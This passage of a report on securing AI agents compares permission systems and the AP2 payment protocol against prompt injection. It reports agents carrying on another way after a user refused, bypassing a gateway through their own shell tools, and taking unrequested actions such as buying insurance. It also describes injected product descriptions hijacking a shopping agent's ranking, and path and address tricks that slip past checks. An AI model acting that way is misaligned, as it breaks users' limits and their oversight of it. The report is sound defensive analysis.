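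Progent's policies were also too strict. When there was no attack, agents using Progent completed 15.6 percentage points fewer tasks. During attacks, the policies blocked between 25 and 77 percent of the calls that would have changed something, depending on the model, but some of those calls were the attacker's, so this range alone is weak evidence that the policies were too strict.

Across all 15 models, Xu, Liu and Nakayama found no significant relation between a model's ability and how often its policies failed. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate with Progent rose from 3.0 percent for the smallest model to 14.2 percent for the one with 32 billion parameters. Larger models in that family followed more injections, and their policies did not make up for it.

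They adapted the rival systems themselves, and those systems were designed mainly for large commercial models. The test is therefore weak evidence about policies written by the best models of late 2026. Shi and colleagues did try different models as the policy writer, with GPT-4o as the agent, and the attack success rate stayed below 5 percent with each.

### Rules from tool descriptions and the request

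CapLite never lets a model decide what to allow. Its code first sorts the tools by verb. A tool counts as read-only if both its name and its description begin with a verb such as "get" or "search". It counts as a write tool if either begins with a verb such as "send" or "delete". CapLite refuses any tool that fits neither group.

Next, code sorts the arguments of each write tool into four groups. The first three are free text, such as the body of a message; dates and times; and yes-or-no settings and fixed menus. Everything else is an authority argument, which determines whom or what the call affects, such as a recipient, an amount, a file or a web address.

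The task then runs in this order:

1. A planner, which sees only the request and the tools' documentation, lists the calls to make. It copies each argument from the request or leaves a placeholder. From this point nothing can add a write call.
2. A reader makes up to ten read-only calls to look things up.
3. For each placeholder, code collects candidate values from the results, and the model picks one. It can't write a value of its own. For an authority argument, the only candidates are values that the request also states.
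4. Before each write call, code checks that every authority argument exactly matches something in the request. If one does not, the remaining write calls don't run.

If the user typed account 4417 and 98 dollars, the planner copies both and the payment runs. The planted line can't change the recipient or add another payment. If the user typed only "pay the bill", both values are placeholders. The request contains neither, so CapLite asks the user to confirm instead of paying.

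This protection doesn't depend on how an attacker words the injection, so finding no successful attacks in 13,935 cases mainly confirms that the code works as designed. Xu, Liu and Nakayama also tried attacks aimed at the design. One told the reader to fetch an attacker's web address, and all 168 attempts failed because CapLite checks the destination of reads too.

In a test on eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when CapLite's final check was removed. When the planner could add write calls after reading tool results, 53 succeeded, because some attackers' goals used only values that the request already contained.

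The way code sorts the arguments limits the guarantee, so injected text can still change a date, the body of a message or the agent's final answer. CapLite also relies on the tools' documentation being accurate. Its verb rule sorted all 74 AgentDojo tools correctly, but it would class a tool called `get_refund` that moves money as read-only if the tool's description began with "Get".

CapLite's utility under attack is 29.0 percent, close to CaMeL's 27.2 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from Granite-4.2-8B, which rarely produced a program for CaMeL. Without that model, the averages are 29.0 percent for CapLite and 28.7 percent for CaMeL. CapLite has a much clearer advantage in token use, with 18 percent as many tokens as CaMeL and fewer than the agent with no defense.

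Under attack, both systems complete little more than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Most of CapLite's loss comes from making small models plan every write call in advance. On the eight models, utility without an attack was 47.2 percent with no defense, 25.6 percent with CapLite and 31.2 percent with CapLite without its final check. The final check therefore accounts for about a quarter of the loss.

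### "Email Josh the notes"

Suppose a user tells an agent to "email Josh the notes". The email tool needs an address, but the request contains only a name, so the agent searches the user's mail and finds `josh@example.com`. CapLite will not use that address without confirmation, because it came from a tool result.

An attacker can send the user an email signed "Josh" from an address similar to the real one, and a search may return the attacker's address. The agent receives both addresses in the same way, and nothing in their text shows which belongs to the Josh the user meant.

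One compromise is to accept a looked-up value if its record matches the user's words. Xu, Liu and Nakayama tried this for the identifiers of files, emails and similar records, so a file called "notes" would count as the notes the user asked for. When they planted records that carried the user's own description, 23 of 103 attacks succeeded. CapLite without the compromise stopped all 104 attacks of this kind. The compromise also barely helped with ordinary tasks, changing utility by between −2.1 and +3.1 points depending on the model.

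A better source for the address is a list that outsiders can't edit. AgentCap can accept a value from that list if the policy's author has labeled the list as trusted. An address book works only if the mail program doesn't add everyone who writes to the user.

On AgentDojo, requests for confirmation accounted for only 8 to 12 percent of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks. The test counted each request as a failure because nobody was there to answer it. But small models often fail before they reach a confirmation request, so with a better planner these requests would probably account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

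### An operator's list of payees

aiAuthZ takes the decision away from both the model and the request. Its policy is on a separate machine for which the agent has no password or key, so even an attacker who controls the agent's computer can't edit it. For each call, a gateway checks the user's role, then the arguments, then a limit on the number of calls. It learns who the user is from a signature on each message, so text that merely claims to come from the owner carries no authority.

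The signature matters when several people can write to the same agent. Kodathala reconstructed nine incidents from an earlier experiment with live agents, and aiAuthZ blocked all nine. A version without signatures blocked four, because it could not distinguish the owner from someone else using a permitted tool. Only the rules on arguments can help against an injected invoice, because the agent is then acting for the real owner.

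In the banking test, the main rule was a list of known payees. The list blocks a payment to 9902 whatever is written in the bill. If the supplier is on the list, "pay the bill" works without the confirmation that CapLite would require. But 4417 belongs to a new supplier, so aiAuthZ blocks that payment even though the user typed the number.

A single refusal of this kind lowered utility from 100 to 80 percent, which implies that each model had only five ordinary tasks. With so few tasks, the true share of legitimate tasks that the list blocks could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent.

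The security evidence is just as limited, with 20 attacked cases per model and an attack that both models already resisted. Even if 14 percent of such attacks worked, there would be no successes in 20 cases about one time in twenty. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including two password changes. But no attack succeeded in the undefended runs, so those calls might not have completed the attacker's goal, or the models might have behaved differently between runs.

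### When the list is worth its refusals

Kodathala concludes that the list was a net cost in this test for a model that already resisted every attack. For real payments, the answer depends on how much an attack would cost. If the list stops every attack, it is worth having when

f × p × L > r × c,

where f is the share of payments that an attacker targets, p is the chance that the attack gets past the model, L is the loss, r is the share of legitimate payments that the list blocks, and c is the cost of sorting out each one.

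Suppose the list blocks one payment in five, each refusal costs $1 worth of someone's time, and a successful attack costs $1,000. The right-hand side is then $0.20, so f × p must exceed 0.0002.

p varies widely between models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times on each model. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09 percent on average against recent Claude models. Anthropic commissioned the tests, and the scenarios included data theft and phishing as well as fraud, so the figures only illustrate how widely p can vary.

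At 19.03 percent, the list is worth having if attackers target more than about one payment in 950. At 0.09 percent, they would have to target more than two in nine, which is implausible for most people. But if the account could lose 50,000 dollars, the threshold for the more resistant model falls to about one in 225. A company that pays large invoices from strangers therefore has a good case for the list, and a stronger one than someone who sends small sums to friends.

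The calculation assumes that a refusal only delays a payment and that every payment goes through the gateway. In Kodathala's trials with two agent programs that still had their own shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

### Too broad, too narrow, or ask

A policy can refuse calls that the user would want, and it can allow calls that the user wouldn't want, which are open to an attacker. If the policy's author doesn't know exactly which calls the user would want, a broader policy reduces false refusals but leaves more for an attacker to use. Most designs deal with the uncertain calls by asking a person. Progent asks about expansions of the policy, CapLite asks about looked-up values, and an operator could let users approve new payees.

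*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 research proposals that let individual users set permissions. None fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. In the five commercial agents the paper examines, users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer whose decisions they could not inspect or control.

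People answer frequent permission prompts badly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

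Anthropic published these figures to support a product that replaces the prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each action. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Still, the decline within sessions fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

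Prompts can also leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

Letting users write their own rules in advance doesn't solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day with an assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

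| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, which passed some actions to the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Four rules the person had set in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Each rule covered one kind of action, such as spending money, and could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never". People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant proposed. The assistant proposed the extra actions without an attacker's involvement, and some were arguably helpful. In the group with rules, everyone who was asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily people extend an agent's authority than of how often they would approve theft.

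Developers' own rules tend to be broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered every command that starts with `python`, which allows almost anything.

These findings matter most for CapLite's confirmations. When the user types only "pay the bill", the only account number the agent can offer for approval may be 9902. CapLite's guarantee covers values that the user stated or confirmed, so a hasty "yes" sends the money to the attacker. A prompt showing that the number came from the bill and that the user has never paid it before would give the user a better chance of catching the fraud.

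Asking users less often, and about larger decisions, may also help. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

A user's refusal also needs to last. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the developer could not tell whether it was still following the limit. Progent's default message after a refusal tells the model to try other tools or arguments. This is useful when the model has made a mistake, but when the user has refused to pay account 9902, the policy also needs a rule that forbids payments to that account through every tool.

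## Signed payment mandates: the Agent Payments Protocol

When a user approves a purchase in an agent's app, the shop and the card company receive only the agent's order and don't see the approval. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns the approval into a signed record, called a mandate, that the shop and the card company can check before any money moves.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The original design had three mandates, for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, but the current version, 0.2, has two. Google released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO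 Alliance*.

### Checkout and payment mandates

A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be closed, fixing one exact purchase, or open, setting limits within which the agent can choose later.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products and assembles the order. A trusted surface, which must not use a language model, shows the user the terms and collects their approval. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment. The other two roles are the merchant and its payment processor.

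| Mandate | Who signs it | What it fixes | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed checkout, user present | The user's key or the agent provider's key | One order that the merchant has already signed | Merchant |
| Closed payment, user present | The user's key or the agent provider's key | Payee, amount, card and a hash of the order | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
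| Open checkout | The user's key or the agent provider's key | The agent's public key and any limits on items and merchants | Merchant |
| Open payment | The user's key or the agent provider's key | The agent's public key and any limits on amount, payee, card or date | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed checkout and payment, user absent | The agent's key | The same details as when the user is present | The same parties, who also check the limits in the open mandates |

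The merchant sees the items, and the payment companies see the amount. The hash lets an investigator match the two mandates if someone disputes the purchase.

The user can sign a mandate with the key of a digital credential from an issuer that the verifiers trust. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can collect the user's approval and sign with its own key, as in the worked example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

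### A purchase with the user present

Suppose a user asks an agent to find shoes, and the agent finds a pair for 199 dollars, the price in that worked example.

1. The agent puts the shoes in a cart, and the merchant signs an order that lists the item and the price.
2. The agent chooses one of the user's cards from the options that the credential provider offers.
3. The agent writes the contents of both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
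4. The trusted surface displays the terms. The user approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the current order.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

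If the merchant raises the price after step 4, the hash of the new order won't match the mandate. If injected text leads the agent to change the payee, the signature will no longer match the contents. Stripe's toolkit has no comparable check in its public code.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) can carry the mandates between the agent and the shop. It requires the Checkout Mandate to include the merchant's signature on the order, so neither side can later substitute different terms.

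### A purchase while the user is away

Now suppose the shoes are a limited edition and the user, who will be busy, wants the agent to buy them within the next hour. The agent drafts two open mandates. Together they allow the agent to buy one pair, identified by product number, from one merchant for up to 200 dollars. The user approves these limits on the trusted surface and leaves.

When the agent finds the shoes for 199 dollars, it signs two closed mandates with its own key and presents them along with the open ones. This works like a chain of two warrants with proof of possession. The merchant checks the limits on the item and the shop, and the payment companies check the limits on the money. Anyone who finds a type of limit they don't recognize must refuse the purchase. A merchant who can't tell whether an order meets the limits can ask for the user to come back and approve the exact order.

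In this example, a planted product description can't make the agent buy different shoes, because the mandate names one product. Other requests are harder to convert into limits. In one example from the documentation, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. Code can check the number of tickets and the price. But the standard item limits can only be checked by comparing product numbers, so the model must either turn "close to the main stage" into a list of specific tickets or leave the phrase out and use its own judgment later.

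The limits are also optional. If the agent drafts mandates with a price ceiling but no list of merchants, it can buy from any merchant, and the verifiers have no basis for rejecting the purchase.

Reuse is another weak point, because the 200-dollar ceiling applies to each payment separately. The agent must not reuse an open mandate unless a verifier rejected the first attempt, but payment companies are allowed, not required, to refuse a second use. This is surprising, since the protocol's designers treat every agent as a possible attacker. They suggest that ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. That check would catch a model misled by injected text, but an attacker who controlled the agent's software could bypass it. For repeat purchases, a mandate can set a total budget, in which case the verifiers must keep a running total.

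### What the model decides before anyone signs

How the agent works out what the user wants is outside the protocol's scope. With the user present, a model can influence the purchase at four points before the signature:

- It interprets the request.
- It reads the merchants' descriptions and ranks the products.
- It chooses a card.
- It writes the contents of the mandates.

If the user will be away at the time of purchase, a model drafts the limits and the user approves them in advance. The model then reads more product descriptions and picks an order, which the agent signs with its key before any person has seen it. The protocol requires ordinary code to do all verification, even if the merchant or the credential provider uses a language model to communicate. But that code only checks the order against the mandate, so it can accept an order the user doesn't want.

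A valid signature on the shoe order proves that someone with the key approved those terms and that nobody has altered them since, provided the key is safe. If the key belongs to the agent's provider, the signature proves only that the provider approved the terms, and other parties have to trust that the provider asked the user. In either case, the signature doesn't prove that the user read or understood the screen, or that the agent compared the shoes fairly with others.

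The mandates have no standard field for the user's original words, partly because the designers want to keep conversations private. An investigator checking whether the agent misread the request therefore needs the provider's records.

AP2's documentation describes mandates as proof of the user's intent. The specification's section on disputes describes them more cautiously, as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. Even that description is accurate only if the trusted surface displayed the terms correctly.

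### Prompt injection in *Whispers of Wealth*

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested whether prompt injection could affect a purchase before the signature. The test shopping system followed AP2's original design, with the user present. Four agents, all using Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, acted as the shopper, merchant, payment processor and credential provider. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

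In the first attack, a dishonest merchant hid instructions in a product description to make the agent rank that product first. In the second, a dishonest user typed requests meant to make the credential provider reveal other customers' data.

| Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | No unexpected product ranked first |
| Instructions in a product description | 10 | The attacker's product ranked first in all 10 |
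| Requests for other customers' data | 10 | The system revealed data in 2 and partly attempted to get it in 3 more |

In six of the ten ranking trials, the result clearly contradicted what the user asked for. In the other four, the attacker's product partially matched the request, so it is less clear how much the planted text affected the result.

The ranking attack succeeded in all ten trials, which would be very unlikely if its true success rate were below about 70 percent, so it worked reliably on this system. The true rate for customer data is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. The tests covered only one model and one shopping request.

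In the ranking trials, an attack counted as successful if the product came first in the list, before the user had chosen or approved anything, so the results don't show how often a person would have bought the wrong shoes. Some buyers would notice a poor match on the approval screen. But a buyer who sees only the agent's first choice, at a reasonable price, has little reason to suspect that a better product was further down.

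The second attack exposed a different fault, in which the system sometimes accepted a customer identity that the user had typed, without checking it again, and then retrieved that customer's data. This made the credential provider a confused deputy. Signatures on mandates can't prevent this, but ordinary access control can, if code takes the customer's identity from the login instead of from the conversation.

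Debi and colleagues recommend checking sensitive tool calls outside the model, which would address this fault, and filtering outside text for injected instructions before a model reads it. They tested neither remedy, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues have shown that an attacker who adapts can get past such a filter. Neither remedy would reliably protect the ranking, because there is no simple rule that code could use to decide which shoes suit a user best.

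### Changes since the study

Version 0.2 replaced the mandates that the study used and added purchases made while the user is away. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection. It lists manipulated product choice as a threat and relies on limits to contain it. An injected description may still lead the agent to make a poor purchase, but only within the limits the user approved.

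This is a reasonable aim for a payment protocol, but it leaves the study's ranking attack possible. It also helps least when the user is present, because closed mandates contain only the order itself and no limits it must meet. The remaining safeguard is the user's own judgment.

The software has changed too. Google now publishes sample programs for both kinds of purchase, and its Gemini assistant uses a newer model than the one in the study. The study tested an early design with an older model, so its figures don't establish how often the same attack would work on Gemini today.

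### Responsibility for a broad grant

Niyikiza compares two warrants for transferring money. One allows transfers of up to 50,000 to anyone for an hour, and the other allows transfers of up to 500 to approved vendors for a minute. Both would permit a genuine payment of 400 to an approved vendor. An attacker could use the first to receive money directly, but could use the second only to send money to businesses the company already pays, so the company would have a better chance of recovering the loss.

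The signature on the first warrant shows who authorized that risk. If a company's engineer wrote that warrant and could easily have used the second one, the company has a weak case for passing the loss to anyone else. Making the company pay also gives it a reason to write narrower warrants.

The argument is weaker for a shopper. Under AP2, the agent drafts the limits, the company that provides the agent may also design the approval screen and sign with its own key, and the shopper only taps once to approve. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a tap is poor evidence that someone weighed the terms. If a provider's software requests permission to buy from any merchant when the task involves only one, the provider should bear at least part of the resulting loss.

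If the signed terms were too broad, a merchant who checked the mandate and delivered the order has a good claim to the money, since only the user and the provider could have noticed the problem. If a payment exceeds the signed limits, responsibility should fall on whoever failed to check them. The signatures help to tell these cases apart, but they don't settle who pays, which AP2's designers leave to the payment networks.

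Accurate records can also fail to settle a dispute. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer recorded the order, the payment service recorded the charge, and the agent's provider recorded the instruction not to buy, but nothing links the charge to that instruction.

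AP2 would prevent this in the simplest case. A user who only wants a search signs no mandate, so a shop that requires one would refuse the order. But if the user had signed an open mandate for clothes the day before and it was still valid, the agent could use it. Every check would pass, because the instruction not to buy would exist only in the provider's records.

Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that the user approves before the agent starts, including "no purchase" where that applies, and linking the records of all the companies involved. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would do part of this. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority.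 Fortune reports that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

### Live use by December 2026

People can now buy things through AP2 with Google's Gemini assistant. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on 17 November 2026 that Gemini's feature for carrying out tasks was free in six countries, with some new features starting in the United States. American Express, Mastercard and Visa secure the AP2 purchases with digital tokens on supported cards, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026). Users can set a hard spending cap in advance. This limits what a manipulated agent can spend, but a dishonest merchant can still try to become the agent's first choice below the cap.

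Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that the card payments are among the features that only US users have so far. Google is gradually adding a page to Google Wallet where users can review purchases made through Gemini. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, found the page working on the web but not yet in the Android app.

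*Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) counted only 26 sites that had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol by early September 2026. This count may miss some shops that could accept a mandate, because AP2 can also run over other protocols.

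## When a check and the running system read a value differently

The limits in an AP2 mandate mostly concern products, payees and amounts, which code can compare directly. Many agents work instead with file paths, web addresses and shell commands. A call containing one of these can satisfy the written limit and still do something the limit was meant to prevent, because the software that checks the call and the software that runs it can interpret the same text differently. *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization-execution gap" for any divergence between what someone intends to authorize and what an agent does. This failure is a narrow, technical case of that gap.

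### A path that leaves its folder

Suppose a warrant lets an agent read files in `/data/`, and the enforcement point checks only whether the path begins with those characters. If injected text leads the model to request `/data/../etc/passwd`, the request passes. But the operating system interprets `..` as "go up one folder", so it opens `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists user accounts on Unix-like systems.

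Let L be the set of strings that the limit accepts, R the set of resources that the issuer meant to allow, and r(s) the resource that the tool reaches when it receives the string s. The limit does its job only if

r(s) ∈ R for every s ∈ L.

The path above is in L, but the file it reaches is not in R. The warrant's other protections don't catch this, because the injected text has not enlarged the permission, every signature is valid, and each child warrant still accepts no more strings than its parent.

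In Niyikiza's March draft, an asterisk matches anything except a slash, so the pattern `/data/*` would reject this path. But it would accept `/data/..`, which names the top folder of the disk. A tool that lists files could then show that folder's contents.

### Web addresses, commands and links

The same problem arises wherever one resource has several names. An internet address usually appears as four numbers, such as 192.0.2.1, but many programs also accept it as a single number:

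192 × 256³ + 0 × 256² + 2 × 256 + 1 = 3221225985.

A rule that blocks an address by comparing text will let the same address through when it is written in another form. This matters most for private addresses, because a program running on a cloud server can often get credentials from one. A web address can also contain a username before the site's name, so it may begin with a trusted company's domain but lead somewhere else, and two programs may treat different parts of it as the site.

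Shell commands are even harder to check, because a shell is a programming language. Before it runs a line, it replaces variables with their values, expands wildcards and runs any commands embedded in the line. A check that examines the line first has to predict all of this, so CapScope rejects embedded commands. Each program also interprets its own options, and one option can make a program that normally prints text write a file.

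In a file system, a symbolic link points to another path, and a hard link is a second name for an existing file. Either can make a file from elsewhere appear to be in a permitted folder. Numeric values can also cause problems, as ScopeGate's bug with NaN showed.

### The four vulnerabilities that Niyikiza cites

*Capability-Based Authorization for AI Agents* reports that in the March 2026 talk, Niyikiza cited four vulnerabilities as evidence that this problem affects real software. All four are listed in CVE, a public catalog of software flaws. Only CVE-2025-66032, in Claude Code, concerns an agent's permission check.

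Claude Code runs some shell commands without asking the user if its code classifies them as read-only. Before version 1.0.93, that code incorrectly parsed some commands involving one-letter options or `$IFS`, a shell variable that holds the characters separating words. A command could pass as read-only and then run arbitrary code, according to MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025). To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to get text into the model's context, as in indirect prompt injection. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported the flaw, and automatic updates delivered the fix (GitLab, *CVE-2025-66032*, 2025).

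CVE-2024-3571 was a flaw in a LangChain component that saves data as files in one folder and names each file with a key. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-3571 Detail* (2024), a key containing steps such as `..` could make the component read or write files anywhere on the computer. Mend.io's *CVE-2024-3571* (2024) lists versions before 0.0.353 as affected. Later code, which Supermodel Tools' *LocalFileStore Class* reproduces, restricts the characters in a key but still permits dots and slashes. It prevents the attack by then working out the file's real path and rejecting the key if that path is outside the folder.

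LlamaIndex's component for importing notes from the Obsidian app didn't check where symbolic links led, so a link among the notes could make it import a file from another folder, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-3046 Detail* (2025). OSV (2025) lists the flaw for versions before 0.5.1. Version 0.5.1 was still vulnerable to hard links, a separate flaw that Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-6210 llama-index-readers-obsidian* lists for versions before 0.5.2. Resolving the path can't reveal a hard link, because the path leads directly to the file.

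LLaMA-Factory is a library for adapting language models. Its chat interface accepted web addresses for images, video and audio and fetched them without checking them, so a logged-in user could make the server contact machines on its internal network or read files from its disk. OSV's *LLaMA Factory's Chat API has Critical SSRF and LFI Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists version 0.9.4 as the fix for this flaw, CVE-2025-61784.

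The flaws in LangChain, LlamaIndex and LLaMA-Factory are ordinary input-handling errors that would exist even if a person supplied the key, folder or address. They matter for agents when a model that has read untrusted text chooses those values. LLaMA-Factory is a weak example of a check and the running system reading a value differently, because no code had checked the address.

Two other cases support Niyikiza's point better. OSV's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code has Sed Command Validation Bypass that Allows Arbitrary File Writes* (November 2025) described another error in Claude Code's read-only check. The error involved `sed`, a text-editing program that usually prints its result but can also write to a file. The two Claude Code records appeared within two weeks of each other, and both errors were in the code that interprets commands.

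OSV's *LangChain* (2026) describes the other case, a set of flaws in LangChain's file tools. A search tool for agents checked the folder where a search began, but not the search pattern or the real location of the files it found. Some permission checks compared only the opening characters of a path, so permission for `/data` could also cover a neighboring folder, `/data-private`. An attacker could use these flaws to read files outside the permitted folder. Version 1.3.9 of the main package fixed the flaws, and the developers had no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

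### Normalize before comparing

The first remedy is to convert each value to a standard form before comparing it with the limit. Niyikiza's drafts include an example limit called `path_containment`, which removes steps such as `..` and extra slashes from a path before comparing it with a permitted folder.

After normalizing a path, the check must also compare it correctly with the permitted folder. Niyikiza's March version says the normalized path must "begin with" that folder. Read literally, this rule has the same fault as LangChain's check, because it would accept `/data-private/pay.txt` when the permitted folder is `/data`. The June version compares whole folder names and requires the path to be the folder itself or to lie beneath it.

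The March version also included sample limits for internet and web addresses, which had to recognize different ways of writing the same number. The June version leaves these out. Its main example names the permitted files, which avoids the problem with `..` because no other spelling of a path matches.

Normalization works only if it follows the same rules as the system that carries out the call. Suppose `/data/reports` is a symbolic link to `/archive/2026`, and the agent asks for `/data/reports/../list.txt`. Code that looks only at the text cancels `reports` against `..` and gets `/data/list.txt`. Linux follows the link first, then goes up one folder and opens `/archive/list.txt`. The check therefore has to follow links too, but a gateway on another machine may not have access to the disk that holds them.

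### Parse the value

The second remedy is to break the value into the parts its format defines and compare those. For a web address, the check would extract the site's name and look it up in a list of permitted sites, instead of searching the whole address for a permitted name.

The software that makes the request should then use the parts that the check extracted. If it parses the original text again, it can still read it differently than the check did. LangChain's corrected file store avoids this for paths, because the function that checks a key returns the real path for the store to use.

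The harness can run a command by starting the program directly with a list of arguments, without a shell. Variables and embedded commands in the arguments then reach the program as plain text. The program still interprets its own options, so a tool that only reads a file is easier to check than a general command that can also do other things.

### Enforce again at the operation

The third remedy is a second check where the operation happens, such as an operating-system sandbox. Niyikiza's talk compared the written limit to a map and the running system to the territory. Normalizing values makes the map more accurate, but a sandbox controls what the running system does. It acts when the operating system opens a file, so it doesn't rely on a guess about what the path means.

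This guard can't be part of the warrant, because the tool finds the resource only after the enforcement point has approved the call. The LangChain advisory recommends, even after the update, giving file tools their own folder and preferably running them in a sandbox.

In the Tenuo test, a redesign with better limits raised the share of violations refused from 87.5 to 100 percent. *Capability-Based Authorization for AI Agents* reports these figures but does not give the number of cases or the details of the test.

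Since 87.5 percent is seven eighths, the test may have had as few as eight violations, with one getting through. If Tenuo redesigned the limits after seeing that failure, a perfect score on the same cases shows only that Tenuo fixed it. Even on eight new cases, a design that missed 30 percent of violations would score perfectly about one time in 17. The result is so far weak evidence that the new limits cover every way of writing a path or address.

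### Time of check and time of use

A correct check can also be out of date by the time the tool acts. Let r(s, t) be the resource that the string s reaches at time t. The enforcement point checks the call at t₁, and the tool carries it out at t₂. The check shows that r(s, t₁) is in R, but the agent's effect depends on r(s, t₂).

Suppose the enforcement point confirms that `/data/report.txt` is an ordinary file in the permitted folder. Before the tool opens it, another program replaces it with a symbolic link to a private file. The tool then opens the private file under the permission for the report. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The agent itself could have started the other program, such as a stranger's test script still running in the background.

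Web addresses have the same weakness, because a domain name can point to different machines at different times. An attacker who controls a domain can point it to a public IP address during the check and a private one when the agent makes the request.

The remedy is to make the check and the operation apply to the same object. A tool can open the file, check the open file and read it through the same handle, so a change to the name no longer matters. Linux can also check a path while opening it, refusing if any link leads outside a given folder. For a web request, the software can connect to the exact address it checked. An open file handle is close to what Hardy meant by a capability.

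The table compares four protections for an agent that should read only one folder. The last column assumes the operating system denies the tool's account access to the file outside that folder, whatever name the tool uses for the file.

| Route to an outside file | Normalize the text | Follow links, then compare | Open only within the folder | Use an account that can't read the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
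| `..` in the path | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Symbolic link | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Symbolic link added after the check | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Hard link | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |

Hours can also pass between checking a value and using it. A user who approves a script in the morning has in effect approved whatever the file contains when the agent runs it in the afternoon. Storing a hash of the script with the approval would solve this, because the harness could refuse to run a changed file.

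### Tool names, versions and hashes

A mismatch can also arise when a tool changes. Suppose a warrant permits calls to a tool named `charge` for amounts up to 50,000, and the tool counts in cents, so the limit is 500 dollars. If the tool's owner releases a version that counts in dollars, the old warrant still matches the tool's name and still permits 50,000, so the limit becomes 50,000 dollars.

The rule that rejects unlisted arguments doesn't help, because the argument's meaning has changed but its name hasn't. If the warrant instead named `charge/v1` and the new tool were called `charge/v2`, the enforcement point would refuse the call until someone issued a new warrant.

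The March draft recommended putting a version or a content hash in each tool's name so that everyone in the chain would refer to the same definition of the tool. The June version drops this recommendation but still requires names to match exactly, without normalization. It leaves the root issuer to check that each name makes sense in its own system. An organization that wants protection against changed tools therefore has to add versions to the names itself.

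A version number works only if the tool's owner remembers to change it. A hash changes automatically, but only when the hashed material does. A hash of the tool's description would catch the switch from cents to dollars if the description stated the unit. It would miss a code change that left the description the same, and a company that calls someone else's tool over the internet usually can't inspect the code.

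Frequent updates also make strict naming inconvenient, because each update invalidates the existing permissions. This matters little for warrants that last a few minutes, but an operator who maintains a policy by hand has to review the limits again for each new version. During that review, someone could notice that the amounts are now in dollars.

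## Harm done through permitted calls

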